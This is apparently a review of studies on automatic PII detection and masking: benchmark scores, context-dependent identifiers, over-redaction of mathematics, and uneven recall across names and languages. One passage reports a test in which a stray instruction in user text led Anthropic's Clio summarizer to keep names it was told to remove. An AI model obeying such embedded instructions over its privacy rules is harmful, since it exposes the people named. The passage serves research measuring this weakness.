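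Zafar and Nowaczyk overstate the risk by treating every miss as exposed data. Qwen's recall on card numbers fell from 1.00 to 0.54 because it often labelled them as Social Security numbers, and its recall on locations fell from 0.94 to 0.47 largely because it included the town in the address. A system that masks all these types would still hide the card numbers and locations. The scoring can also understate the risk, because it accepts any overlap between the detection and the identifier, so a name can count as found even if the surname is still readable.

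Some of Qwen's other failures are more serious. For 14 of the 560 messy texts, its output wasn't valid JSON, the data format the prompt required, so the program had no spans to mask. For one chatty message containing a full name and an email address, it returned an empty list. A system that passes text on whenever the detector returns no spans would have leaked everything in these messages.

### Partial mentions and the REDACT benchmark

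Writers often shorten identifiers, as in "J. Smith" or "card ending 8473". Datasets differ in whether they label these, according to Hsu and Berlin, who chose to label the last four digits of a card number. These digits don't identify anyone by themselves, but they can help an impostor who already has the customer's name, because some companies ask for them as a security check.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores partial mentions separately. It contains 13,427 synthetic records with 324,078 labelled identifiers of 51 types, in 25 languages and nine scripts. A language model wrote the records using a catalogue of 4,127 ways identifiers can appear. The researchers varied nine properties of the records, including language, length, subject and file format. Covering every combination would have taken almost 10.9 million records, so they planned a much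 smaller set in which every pair of values occurs at least once.

Each identifier has a label for its form. "Complete" means written in full, "partial" means shortened, and "obfuscated" means masked or distorted. A second label gives its sensitivity:

- The high tier consists of religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, trade union membership, health, allergies, criminal offences and date of birth.
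- The medium tier covers most direct identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and passport numbers.
- The low tier covers details such as city, job title and gender.

The researchers ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language. The first F1 score in the table counts a detection as correct if it overlaps at all with an identifier of the same type, and the second requires an exact match.

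| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact | Recall, high tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

Presidio's recall was 0.23 on complete mentions, 0.02 on partial ones and 0.07 on obfuscated ones. On partial mentions, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 0.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.84. Presidio's recall was also lower on the high tier (0.07) than on the low tier (0.23), whereas the other four detectors had their best recall on the high tier.

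Presidio's scores partly depend on which types of information it is built to find. Its standard list has no type for allergies, criminal offences, sexual orientation or trade union membership, so it misses these even when the text states them plainly. Its high-tier score of 0.07, like StarPII's results on ordinary prose, therefore mainly reflects its label set and is little evidence of how it handles unusual spelling.

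The drop from 0.23 to 0.02 is better evidence about form, because it compares Presidio with itself. A pattern for a nine-digit number can't match the last four digits alone. But partial mentions may also be more common for some types and languages, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this. REDACT's software can hold the identifiers fixed while changing one property of the text, which would help separate these causes, but Vats and colleagues leave that for later work.

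The "obfuscated" scores are the least useful because they combine two very different kinds of text. One is placeholders such as "[NAME]" and "REDACTED", which expose nobody if a detector misses them. According to OpenAI's model card, Privacy Filter isn't meant to label placeholders, so it is penalized here for correctly skipping them. The other is text with simulated scanning errors, such as a zero in place of the letter O, where a miss can expose someone. Presidio's score of 0.07 could therefore mean a serious leak or almost none.

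The sensitivity tiers also need caution. Two people who checked a sample of 510 identifiers agreed on the tier 90.5% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance because most identifiers of a given type get the same tier. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Vats and colleagues also explain much of Privacy Filter's high-tier recall by its broad label for account numbers, which is puzzling because their own rules put account numbers in the medium tier. The labels for form are more reliable, with the human checks matching them 99.8% of the time.

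The language models may have had an advantage, since a language model wrote the test texts. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that these texts may state religion or health more clearly than real ones do. Claude Opus 4.6 also helped to compile the catalogue of forms, and another Claude model came first. This is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.02 and 0.84 on partial mentions, but it makes Claude's small lead over GPT-4.1 less meaningful.

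Newer models have superseded several of the models tested. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are older than the two models that Hsu and Berlin used as reviewers, and Qwen2.5-3B dates from 2024, so their scores probably understate what a current language model can do. The GLiNER model in REDACT is general-purpose and predates the PII versions from NVIDIA and Fastino (the latter is GLiNER2-PII, by Zaratiana and colleagues).

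Hsu and Berlin tested both of these newer versions, with thresholds set to raise false alarms in at most 0.1% of real chat conversations. On Nemotron-PII, the NVIDIA and Fastino models detected 99.7% and 97.5% of the texts containing a card number. On another synthetic dataset, from AI4Privacy, they detected only 69% and 57%. The datasets differ in language as well as format. NVIDIA's model had also trained on other examples from Nemotron-PII, so its 99.7% was measured on text much like its training data.

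## Identifiers that only the context reveals

A masking system can also miss an identifier in an ordinary form, because the same characters often mean something harmless. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Redact or Keep?*, give the example of "Riemann", which is a mathematical term in "Riemann sums" and a student's surname in "Hi, I'm Maria Riemann". May, Jordan and Brown are names, but also a month, a country and a colour. A ten-digit number can be a phone number in a support transcript and an account number in a bank record, as Priyadarshini and Ghanem (2026) note in *ASIRF*. Only the surrounding text shows which meaning applies. All three maskers that Singh and Narayanan tested returned more empty outputs on ambiguous texts than on plain ones.

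### Missing, late and distant clues

OpenAI measured how much Privacy Filter depends on such clues, using three sets of about 1,200 short English texts. In the first set, a phrase naming the type of identifier comes just before it, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571". In the second, the phrase comes just after. The third contains only the identifiers. The table gives OpenAI's recall figures.

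| Type | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Person | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| URL | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.835 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Password or key | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| All types | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

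OpenAI's Privacy Filter hardly needs a clue from the context to detect email addresses, because their form is distinctive, but it depends heavily on one for phone numbers and dates. It does poorly on physical addresses even when a clue precedes them, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. Uppala, who tested the same model on 32 datasets, also found email addresses the easiest type to detect, but found names the hardest. The results probably differ because some of those datasets consist of news text, which names many politicians and athletes, and Privacy Filter is meant to mask only private people.

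Bare numbers are common in chats, so it is reasonable to test a model on them, even though a human reader couldn't say what "442 222 47571" is either. If someone asks for a customer's number and the customer types only the digits, a system that masks each message separately will process the digits without the question.

The results for late clues are harder to explain, because in these short sentences the clue is only a few words away, well within the model's range. One possible cause is that the model didn't learn to use later text until its final stage of training. Another is that people usually write "my number is" before the number, so the clue probably came first in the training examples too.

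In some of these misses, the model may have detected the identifier but labelled it as the wrong type, and a system would mask it anyway. With no clue, a quarter of the model's account-number detections were wrong, and some of those were probably phone numbers. But these errors can't explain most of the missed phone numbers. If the eight types are about equally common, as the averages suggest, the model missed roughly 100 phone numbers and produced only about 40 false account numbers. Elsewhere, the model card gives a different recall, 0.956, for what appear to be the same 1,181 texts with the clue first, so the differences between the three sets are safer to rely on than the exact figures.

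The clue that reveals an identifier can also be pages away from it. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user says early in a chat that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, then writes much later, after unrelated conversation, that marigold is 7281-0543-98217. Linking the two statements takes only one step of reasoning, but Privacy Filter's recall fell as the distance between them grew. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the training data contains too few references of this kind.

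The model's limited attention range is a second possible cause, although this is an inference from the design that OpenAI doesn't mention. With eight layers that each reach 128 tokens, information can travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. A definition further back cannot affect how the model labels the number, even though the model accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens. More training examples might therefore improve recall at short distances, but they couldn't help beyond 1,024 tokens, where the model would have to recognise the number from its form and the words near it.

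Prompted language models don't have this particular limit, but they can also do badly on long texts. Zhang and colleagues asked Gemma E4B, a small model from Google, to list the PII in whole tutoring dialogues. Its average recall was 0.54 on dialogues of under 2,000 characters and 0.11 on those of 20,000 or more. The much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 0.770 on a platform with short dialogues and 0.389 on one with long dialogues. Length can't fully explain Gemini's drop, however, because its recall was 0.939 on a second set of dialogues from the same platform, which were chosen for their ambiguous names and were even longer on average. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two sets.

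A clue can also be false. OpenAI generated 178 texts that attach a harmless description to an identifier. One calls an email address a painting title. Another reads "This is a dice-roll sequence: 298212770451", but the number is a customer's gift card. The only hint is that an ordinary die can't land on 9, 8, 7 or 0. Privacy Filter's recall on these texts was 0.687, which falls between its results when a clue came before the identifier and when there was no clue. The mix of identifier types may differ from that in the clue tests, so the comparison can't show whether a false clue is worse than none.

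### Names that resemble other things

Adomite is a real surname, but it is one letter away from the mineral adamite, and most readers would take it for a substance in the sentence "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site". In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 12,000 such names to test whether language models recognise them.

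The researchers took names from genealogy sites and other public lists and kept those exactly one letter away from the name of a place, company, syndrome, bacterium or mineral. Examples are Canad, Versache and Adomite. They removed any name that also belonged to a real non-human entity, so that each remaining name could, in principle, only be a person's. GPT-4o wrote two-sentence templates that make sense with the name of either a person or a non-human entity, and two people checked them. One template reads "I eagerly learned about [MASK]", followed by a remark about "the subject's true nature". Five templates for each type of name gave about 60,000 texts. For comparison, the researchers also tested 200 of the most common American first names.

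They ran 12 language models with a prompt that lists types of PII, along with two conventional tools, Flair and PrivateAI. The table shows recall for seven of these 14 systems. A name counts as found only if the system labels it as a person. The "all five" column weights each type by its number of names.

| System | Place | Company | Syndrome | Bacterium | Mineral | All five | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
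| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.996 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.993 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.981 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.962 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.865 |
| Flair | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.965 |

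Pham and colleagues report that recall falls by 20–40%. In the weighted column, the drop ranges from 14 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 37 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama was the only model whose recall did not fall, but it missed 13% of the common names, and nearly 5% of the names it reported on the ambiguous texts were wrong.

These figures overstate how many names would stay readable. GPT-4o labelled a third of the company-like names as organisations and missed almost none of them, so a system that masks organisations would still hide them. Mineral-like names pose a greater risk, because GPT-4o left 84% of them out of its output. Across all five types, GPT-5-mini gave no label to about 3% of names, and GPT-4o gave none to about 16%.

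The texts are also hard for people. The researchers asked 204 volunteers to classify names that the models often got wrong, and the volunteers recognised only 66% of them as people's names. They also mistook 40% of the well-known non-human names for people's names. Many of the templates don't show whether the name belongs to a person. The models did best on the place-like names, whose templates refer to the name as "she", which suggests that the models use context when it is there. Pham and colleagues reply that a person would at least notice that the text contains a proper name. That would be enough for masking, since a cautious system can hide any name it can't classify.

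Usernames made of ordinary words are even harder to detect. GPT-5-mini's recall was 0.37 on Reddit usernames such as "day-of-the-dog" in sentences where the phrase could be read as an adjective, compared with 0.87 on the names of very active accounts.

Pham and colleagues then tested what happens when the text contains something that looks like an instruction. They used Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its Claude models without staff reading the conversations. In Clio's first step, Claude summarises each conversation and is told to leave out PII and all proper nouns. The researchers wrote requests asking a chatbot to paraphrase the benchmark texts. A second version also told the chatbot to keep the name intact, "even if it looks like a typo". The user means this instruction for the chatbot, but the summariser also receives it and may follow it.

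The share of summaries containing the name rose from 3.92% to 18.20%, averaged over the five types. For common names it stayed at 7.6%, a rate due mostly to names like Austin and Virginia that are also places. So the added instruction increased leaks only for names that don't look like names. The averages weight all five types equally, though there are nine times as many syndrome-like names as mineral-like ones. Weighted by number of names, the share rose from about 1.8% to 8.4%, which is still more than a fourfold increase.

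A name in a summary isn't public yet, because Clio then groups the summaries, discards small groups and has Claude rate the privacy of what remains. The researchers tested the rating step on the leaked summaries and found that it usually gave them low scores, but summaries with mineral-like names averaged 3.35 out of 5, above the cutoff of 3. They didn't run the grouping steps, and the Claude versions they used date from 2024 and early 2025.

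Newer models are much better at detecting the names. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report a recall of 0.92 to 0.93 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, with no false detections. They conclude that current models may have closed the gap and that the benchmark needs to be harder. They didn't repeat the Clio test, so it is unclear whether newer models are also less affected by stray instructions.

### Sums that resemble identifiers

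The more common error with numbers is masking harmless text. Zhou and colleagues studied 1,000 maths tutoring sessions, containing 115,620 messages, that the tutoring platform had already masked using Presidio and its own rules. The platform couldn't share the originals, so the researchers had a language model judge each redaction from the surrounding messages and look for PII that the platform had missed. They first refined the prompt by checking the model's work on 100 sessions.

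The review found missed PII in 201 messages, 159 of which contained a person's name. The repaired dataset, MathEd-PII, has 1,424 names, so the platform had missed roughly one name in nine. The true share may be higher, because the reviewing model could also miss names. Twelve of the items found were ages and dates, which the platform was never meant to mask, so they do not count as masking failures.

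Other small differences, besides the capital letter in "hey Olivia", also decided whether Presidio caught a name. In the same set of simulated examples, it found the name in "Hi Alex," but missed it without the comma. A two-word greeting contains so little context that a comma can change the result. Presidio also found the name in "i am Lam" but missed it in "I am Lam".

The same system had also masked a great deal of mathematics. The review judged that 99% of the driving licence redactions and 93% of the phone number redactions weren't PII. One student had probably typed "180/pi", and the platform's system had replaced the 180 with a course-number placeholder. Fractions such as 4/12 look like dates, and when the researchers ran Presidio on the repaired dataset, it flagged 3,386 false dates, although the dataset contains only a handful of real ones. Passages dense with mathematics made up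 37% of the corpus but contained 55.5% of the false redactions. In those passages, the platform's system had made almost five false redactions for each correct one. Invented names in word problems ("If Alex has 5 apples") also led to false redactions.

Zhou and colleagues also tried newer language models on the repaired dataset, with a basic prompt:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
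| Presidio | 0.254 | 0.747 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.759 | 0.707 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.887 | 0.760 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.911 | 0.730 |

The language models avoided most of Presidio's over-redaction but missed about as much PII. They may even have had an advantage, since a language model had set the labels and written the surrogates. Their F1 scores were much higher than Presidio's, but the students named in the transcripts would be no safer.

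### Why correcting one error can worsen the other

Most detectors give each candidate a score and mask those above a threshold. The choice of threshold hardly matters for email addresses, because almost nothing else looks like one. But among ambiguous strings, real identifiers and harmless text get similar scores, so lowering the threshold to catch more identifiers also masks more harmless text.

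The tutoring platform's system made 941 driving licence redactions, but the repaired dataset contains only two licence numbers. Switching off that detector would restore more than 900 pieces of mathematics and leave two people's licence numbers in the text. A researcher studying fractions may think that worthwhile, but any harm would fall on the two licence holders.

Using a second model to review the first one's detections involves the same trade-off. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, two small detectors mark anything that might be PII. For most of these detections, a reviewer then decides whether to redact or keep the text. The researchers tested the system on 130 dialogues that contain both students' real names and the names of characters in word problems. On the platform with shorter dialogues, one of the detectors working alone had a precision of 0.408 and a recall of 0.966.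 The full system, with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model as reviewer, had a precision of 0.899 and a recall of 0.892. The full system over-redacted far less but missed about three times as many identifiers, although the counts are small (around 13 instead of four).

On the platform with longer dialogues, the single detector had a recall of 0.871. Adding the second detector and a small reviewer, RoBERTa, cut recall to 0.654 with no gain in precision, which left roughly 600 more identifiers readable. With the large Gemma reviewer, recall on the same dialogues rose to 0.945. The researchers found that RoBERTa had learned shortcuts, such as leaving names unmasked if they often occur in word problems, which fail when a student has one of those names. In one dialogue, 10 of 56 mentions of "Isaac" stayed readable, so the name was still exposed.

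Written rules can fail in the same way. The Gemma reviewer's prompt includes an instruction to redact when in doubt but keep names in word problems, an exception that greatly improved its F1. But if a tutor made up a problem about the student, such as "Olivia has 12 apples and eats 5," the rule would require the reviewer to keep her name.

Changing a threshold can only trade false positives against missed identifiers, whereas better information can reduce both. Zhou and colleagues first tried a prompt with a general warning about mathematics, but it made little difference, and both precision and recall fell slightly for Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the model whether each message came from a mathematical passage worked a little better. In mathematical passages, Gemini 3 Pro's precision rose from 0.800 to 0.819 and its recall from 0.591 to 0.618.

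Another approach, used by Priyadarshini and Ghanem, is to have language models look up what counts as sensitive in the type of document they are checking. On documents from an invented archive, with made-up types of sensitive information, the lookup raised one model's recall from 0.698 to 0.908 but raised two others' by only about 0.03. It can also produce more false alarms. On financial documents, the model with the best recall found 80% of the sensitive values, while Privacy Filter, which has no labels for many of them, found 27%. However, the model's precision was 0.51, compared with 0.68 for Privacy Filter.

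Even with the extra label, Gemini 3 Pro's recall in the mathematical passages stayed well below its 0.815 in the rest of the tutoring dialogues. Presidio, which uses much less context, had nearly the same recall in both (0.720 and 0.756). The most likely explanation is that the surrounding mathematics caused Gemini to misclassify some real students as characters in word problems.

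## Uneven protection across names and languages

Masking systems find some names more reliably than others, so people in the same dataset can get unequal protection. In Privacy Filter's model card, OpenAI warns that the model may miss uncommon names, names that follow regional conventions, initials and references with many honorifics. OpenAI also warns that performance may drop on non-English text and non-Latin scripts.

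### How uneven recall arises

A detector learns what names look like from training examples that favour some languages. *NameTag 3* (2025) describes an NER tool trained on 21 datasets in 17 languages. Fifteen of the datasets are in Latin script, three are Chinese, two are Arabic and one is Ukrainian. If a name is rare in the training data, the detector has to rely on the rest of the sentence, which may be only "hi im". Familiarity isn't the only factor, though. In their benchmark of ambiguous names, Pham and colleagues found that recall on names resembling companies or bacteria generally rose with the number of Google results for the name, while recall on names resembling minerals rose slightly and then fell.

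Labels can also fit some names badly. An operator who wants to mask surnames but keep first names needs a detector that can tell them apart, but Hungarian and Chinese names put the surname first, and Russian names include a patronymic, formed from the father's name, that is neither. When Vats and colleagues ran six automatic quality checks on REDACT, their benchmark in 25 languages, it failed only the check that full names were correctly split into parts. The splitting was worst for patronymics, compound surnames and unusual name orders. Honorifics cause a milder problem. If a detector marks "Tanaka-san" and the answer key has only "Tanaka", strict scoring counts an error even though the name is hidden.

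Many scripts have no capital letters, which makes names harder to find for a detector that relies on them, as Presidio seemed to when it missed "hey olivia". In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the woman's name Asha looks identical to the word for hope, whereas English capitalizes the name Hope. Chinese and Japanese also use few spaces, and Graehl notes that a single token can contain the end of one part of a name and the start of the next.

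Many people also mix languages within a sentence (code-mixing or code-switching). *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a dataset of mixed Hindi and English, includes text that moves between Devanagari and the Roman alphabet. Mixed text is awkward for systems that choose a detector by language. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a language and country as input and runs the patterns written for that combination. If someone writes from India about a Belgian identity number, the Indian patterns may not match it.

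There is little evidence on how many identifiers systems miss because of code-switching. Singh and Narayanan's maskers returned no more empty outputs on cross-lingual text than on basic text, but the number of empty outputs is only a lower bound on leaks. Vats and colleagues varied the amount of code-switching in REDACT but did not report its effect on recall.

### Tests that change only the name

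The clearest way to measure unequal treatment is to put different names into the same text. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) took 32 messages from real customer-service conversations, such as "the order is under [name]", and replaced the names with others from US mortgage applications, New York City birth records and the list of members of Congress. The mortgage and birth records supplied only given names, and the researchers kept a name only if more than 75% of the people with it (or, for births, their mothers) reported the same race or ethnicity.

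They then ran three maskers: Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud Data Loss Prevention and Presidio. Rare names might be harder to detect whatever group they belong to, so they matched the mortgage names by how common they are in the US population. They made two separate comparisons because the Asian and Pacific Islander names were much rarer than the others. The table shows the percentage of names each masker missed.

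| Names | Group | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, first matched set | Black | 20.0 | 18.1 | 29.5 |
| | Hispanic | 28.4 | 12.4 | 24.7 |
| | White | 21.3 | 18.5 | 20.0 |
| Mortgage, second matched set | Asian and Pacific Islander | 38.2 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| | White | 25.3 | 18.6 | 25.8 |
| New York births | Asian and Pacific Islander | 21.3 | 43.6 | 22.0 |
| | Black | 28.9 | 56.3 | 32.6 |
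| | Hispanic | 20.1 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| | White | 26.9 | 29.2 | 25.9 |
| Congress (full names) | Asian and Pacific Islander | 23.0 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| | Black | 15.2 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| | Hispanic | 13.9 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| | White or other | 12.1 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

Google had the largest gap, missing 51.2% of Asian and Pacific Islander names but 18.6% of White names that were about equally common. Presidio's gap on the same names was not statistically significant. The results for Black names are less consistent. In the matched set, which has only 20 Black names, Presidio missed them more often than White names, and Amazon missed them slightly less often. In the New York set, all three maskers missed Black names most often, and Google missed 62.8% of Black girls' names, but the researchers didn't match the names in that set by frequency.

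Part of the gap for Asian names comes from short names that are also English words, such as "In", "My", "Do" and "So". Across all groups, the maskers missed 42% of given names with another meaning and 24% of the rest. But length and double meanings don't explain all the differences between groups. Asian names had higher miss rates than White and Hispanic names at nearly every length, and the maskers missed "Blessing", which Mansfield and colleagues class as a Black name, far more often than "Joy", which they class as Asian.

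The wording around the name affected the miss rate even more than the group did, with averages ranging from 6% to 100% depending on the message. Full names were much easier to find, so the rates for given names probably overstate the risk in formal documents. Those rates are more relevant to chats, where people often sign with a first name.

Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, found similar gaps in hospital discharge notes, which are much longer. They filled 100 templates with 16 sets of names that varied by gender, race, popularity and decade, and ran nine systems on the resulting 16,000 notes. Most systems had statistically significant gaps by race and popularity. The services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google had higher recall on White and Hispanic names than on Black and Asian ones.

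The study's measure of bias makes these gaps look small because it averages the absolute differences between each group's recall and the overall recall. NeuroNER, a clinical masking tool with an overall recall of 0.944, scored 0.045 for race. Suppose three of four equal-sized groups have the same recall and the fourth's is lower by g. The overall recall is then g/4 below the three and 3g/4 above the fourth, so the average difference is (3 × g/4 + 3g/4)/4 = 0.375g. A score of 0.045 would then mean a gap of 12 percentage points. NeuroNER did particularly badly on Asian names, so the true pattern may be close to this.

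A tool can have a low bias score and still protect names poorly. Philter, a rule-based tool, had almost the same recall for every racial group, but it missed about a fifth of all names, and most of what it marked wasn't a name.

Xiao and colleagues also report that the systems found the rarest White names more reliably than more popular Asian names. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because they measured popularity separately for each gender. Their rare names for girls therefore include Glenn, Lyle and Heath, which would have appeared often in a detector's training data as men's names.

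Their retraining experiment is better evidence that the choice of training names matters. They trained NeuroNER further on clinical notes containing either 160 names drawn from all 16 sets or 160 very popular names, and tested it on other names. With the diverse names, recall rose from 0.953 to 0.978 and the bias score for race fell from 0.044 to 0.019. With the popular names, recall fell to 0.865 and the bias score rose to 0.065. The notes came from the same source in both cases, so the difference must come mainly from the names.

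Most of the systems also did better when a name's usual gender matched the text around it, as with a man's name after "Mr." This could put some transgender patients at greater risk if their records combine a new name with an old title or pronoun.

### What a five-point gap means in people

Suppose a dataset names 10,000 people from group A and 10,000 from group B, once each. A masker with a recall of 0.95 on group A's names and 0.90 on group B's would leave 500 people in group A exposed and 1,000 in group B, so group B's risk would be twice as high. With recalls of 0.70 and 0.65, it would leave 3,000 and 3,500 people exposed, and group B's risk would be only 17% higher. As maskers improve, the same five-point gap in recall becomes a larger relative difference in risk.

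Repeated mentions increase both numbers, because one miss is enough to expose a person. If each name appears twice and misses are independent, the masker exposes 10,000 × (1 − 0.95²) = 975 people in group A and 10,000 × (1 − 0.90²) = 1,900 in group B. In practice, a masker that misses a name once is more likely to miss it again, so the true numbers would lie between these and the original 500 and 1,000.

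### Whether the gaps persist

In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to newer systems and more types of identifier. They replaced the names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers in English hospital notes with fake ones typical of speakers of five other languages, and left the rest of the text unchanged. The table shows recall for four of the models.

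| Model | US English | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The researchers had trained BERT, ClinicalBERT and Qwen on notes with US identifiers, and all three did worse on at least some of the notes with non-US identifiers. Llama, a much larger model that received only a prompt, performed about equally well on both. But about a quarter of what it marked as PII in the US notes wasn't PII, and it processed only 10 words per second, compared with about 2,000 for BERT.

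BERT's weakness seems to come from its narrow training rather than from any inherent difficulty in the other identifiers. After training on every variety except Mandarin, its recall on Mandarin identifiers was 0.993. That figure is probably optimistic, because the same software generated the identifiers for both training and testing, and it has few names for some languages.

Zambare and colleagues conclude that men's and women's names get equal protection because the differences in recall were generally below 0.05. That threshold is generous for a masker with high recall, since a difference just under 0.05 would nearly double the risk in the example above.

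Gemini 3.0's high recall on Pham and colleagues' ambiguous names also suggests that the gap is narrowing in the largest models. But neither study tested Amazon's or Google's masking services, so it is unknown whether the large gaps Mansfield and colleagues found in those services remain.

### Privacy Filter across languages

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on several sets of synthetic text. On an existing dataset in six European languages, its recall ranged from 0.937 (Dutch) to 0.969 (French), with English at 0.965. OpenAI then had language models write texts in 13 languages that were rare or absent in the synthetic part of the training data. For 11 of these languages, and for English as a comparison, it also repeated its test that places a clue before the identifier.

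| Language | Recall, new synthetic text | Recall, clue first |
|---|---|---|
| English | not tested | 0.956 |
| Portuguese | 0.931 | 0.760 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.921 | 0.786 |
| Indonesian | 0.897 | 0.718 |
| Russian | 0.890 | 0.793 |
| Hindi | 0.889 | 0.790 |
| Korean | 0.887 | 0.821 |
| Turkish | 0.883 | 0.715 |
| Urdu | 0.877 | 0.759 |
| Bengali | 0.875 | 0.741 |
| Japanese | 0.866 | 0.758 |
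| Modern Standard Arabic | 0.856 | 0.719 |
| Western Punjabi | 0.853 | not tested |
| Hausa | 0.801 | not tested |

English scored at least 13 points higher than any other language when the clue came first, even though a clue should make detection easier. The gap between English and Turkish is 24 points, or 15 points using the model card's other figure for English, 0.863.

The script doesn't seem to be the main problem. Turkish and Indonesian had the lowest recall on the texts with clues, although both use the Latin alphabet, as Hausa usually does. Russian, Hindi and Mandarin did better than Turkish on both sets. Korean had the second-highest recall, after English, on the texts with clues, but partly because the model marked more text in the Korean set, where its precision was only 0.651.

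### Name, language or test text

A single recall figure for Turkish combines the effects of Turkish names, the surrounding Turkish language and the quality of the test text. Swapping names within the same text, as Mansfield, Xiao and Zambare and their colleagues did, isolates the effect of the name or other identifier. To isolate the effect of the language, a tester would have to put the same identifier into equivalent sentences in several languages. OpenAI's tests vary all these factors at once, and the model card doesn't break down each language's results by type of identifier. Low recall in Turkish could therefore come from names, from local address formats or from the model's weaker understanding of clues in the surrounding text.

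The test text can matter more than the language. Uppala measured Privacy Filter's F1 on names in a multilingual dataset of general text and got 0.07 for Portuguese, 0.027 for Ukrainian and 0.038 for Farsi. On OpenAI's synthetic text, its F1 was 0.933 for Portuguese, 0.895 for Russian, which also uses Cyrillic, and 0.878 for Urdu, which uses a form of the Arabic script. So neither Portuguese nor the Cyrillic and Arabic scripts can be the main reason for Uppala's near-zero scores. A more likely reason, as with the news text in Uppala's other datasets, is that many of the people named are public figures.

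Uppala also checked whether the model does badly in some scripts because it splits their words into more tokens. Farsi had one of the lowest scores even though its words averaged 1.65 tokens, not many more than the 1.40 for English. Hindi words averaged 1.94 tokens, but Hindi scored 0.268, higher than the average for the languages in Latin script. Uppala thinks gaps in the training data are the most plausible explanation, but says the study can't separate them from the effect of the script. On customer-support messages, which are closer to what Privacy Filter was built for, its F1 was slightly higher in French, German and Spanish than in English.

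Low scores can also come from the list of identifiers in the test. Rajgarhia and colleagues tested 13 combinations of language and country and found a recall of 0.362 for conventional NER models, 0.437 for GPT-4o and 0.605 for their own combination of patterns and GPT-4o. But their test covers more than 300 types of PII, while the NER models typically have four labels. The researchers also used different NER models for different languages, so a low score for Polish, for example, may reflect the model they chose.

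Labels written by a language model can also hide errors. When Graehl added human-labelled text to his training data, his tagger's F1 rose by ten points on human-labelled tests in seven languages but hardly changed on model-labelled tests in 35. Some of that gain probably came from learning the human annotators' conventions, such as where a name ends. But he had no human-labelled test for most of the 35 languages, so he couldn't check whether the tagger had improved there.

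## Why high benchmark scores coexist with leaking documents

OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.960 for Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic dataset in six European languages from the AI4Privacy project. On SPY, a synthetic collection of medical consultations and legal questions, the same model scored 0.545. After further training on a tenth of SPY's training texts, its SPY score rose to 0.962. Most of that rise came from learning SPY's labelling conventions, and only a small part from finding identifiers the model had previously missed.

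### Real misses and differences in labelling policy

The table gives OpenAI's results on SPY before and after the extra training.

| Share of SPY training texts used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.983 |

These figures count tokens. If SPY's labels cover 1,000 tokens of PII, the original model finds 795 of them, misses 205 and also marks about 1,125 unlabelled tokens. After training on a tenth of the texts, it misses 40 and marks only 37 unlabelled tokens. The original model's F1 is low mainly because of its false alarms. Without them, its F1 would have been 0.89, even though it would still have missed 205 tokens. If it had missed only 40 tokens but its precision had stayed at 0.414, its F1 would have risen only to 0.58.

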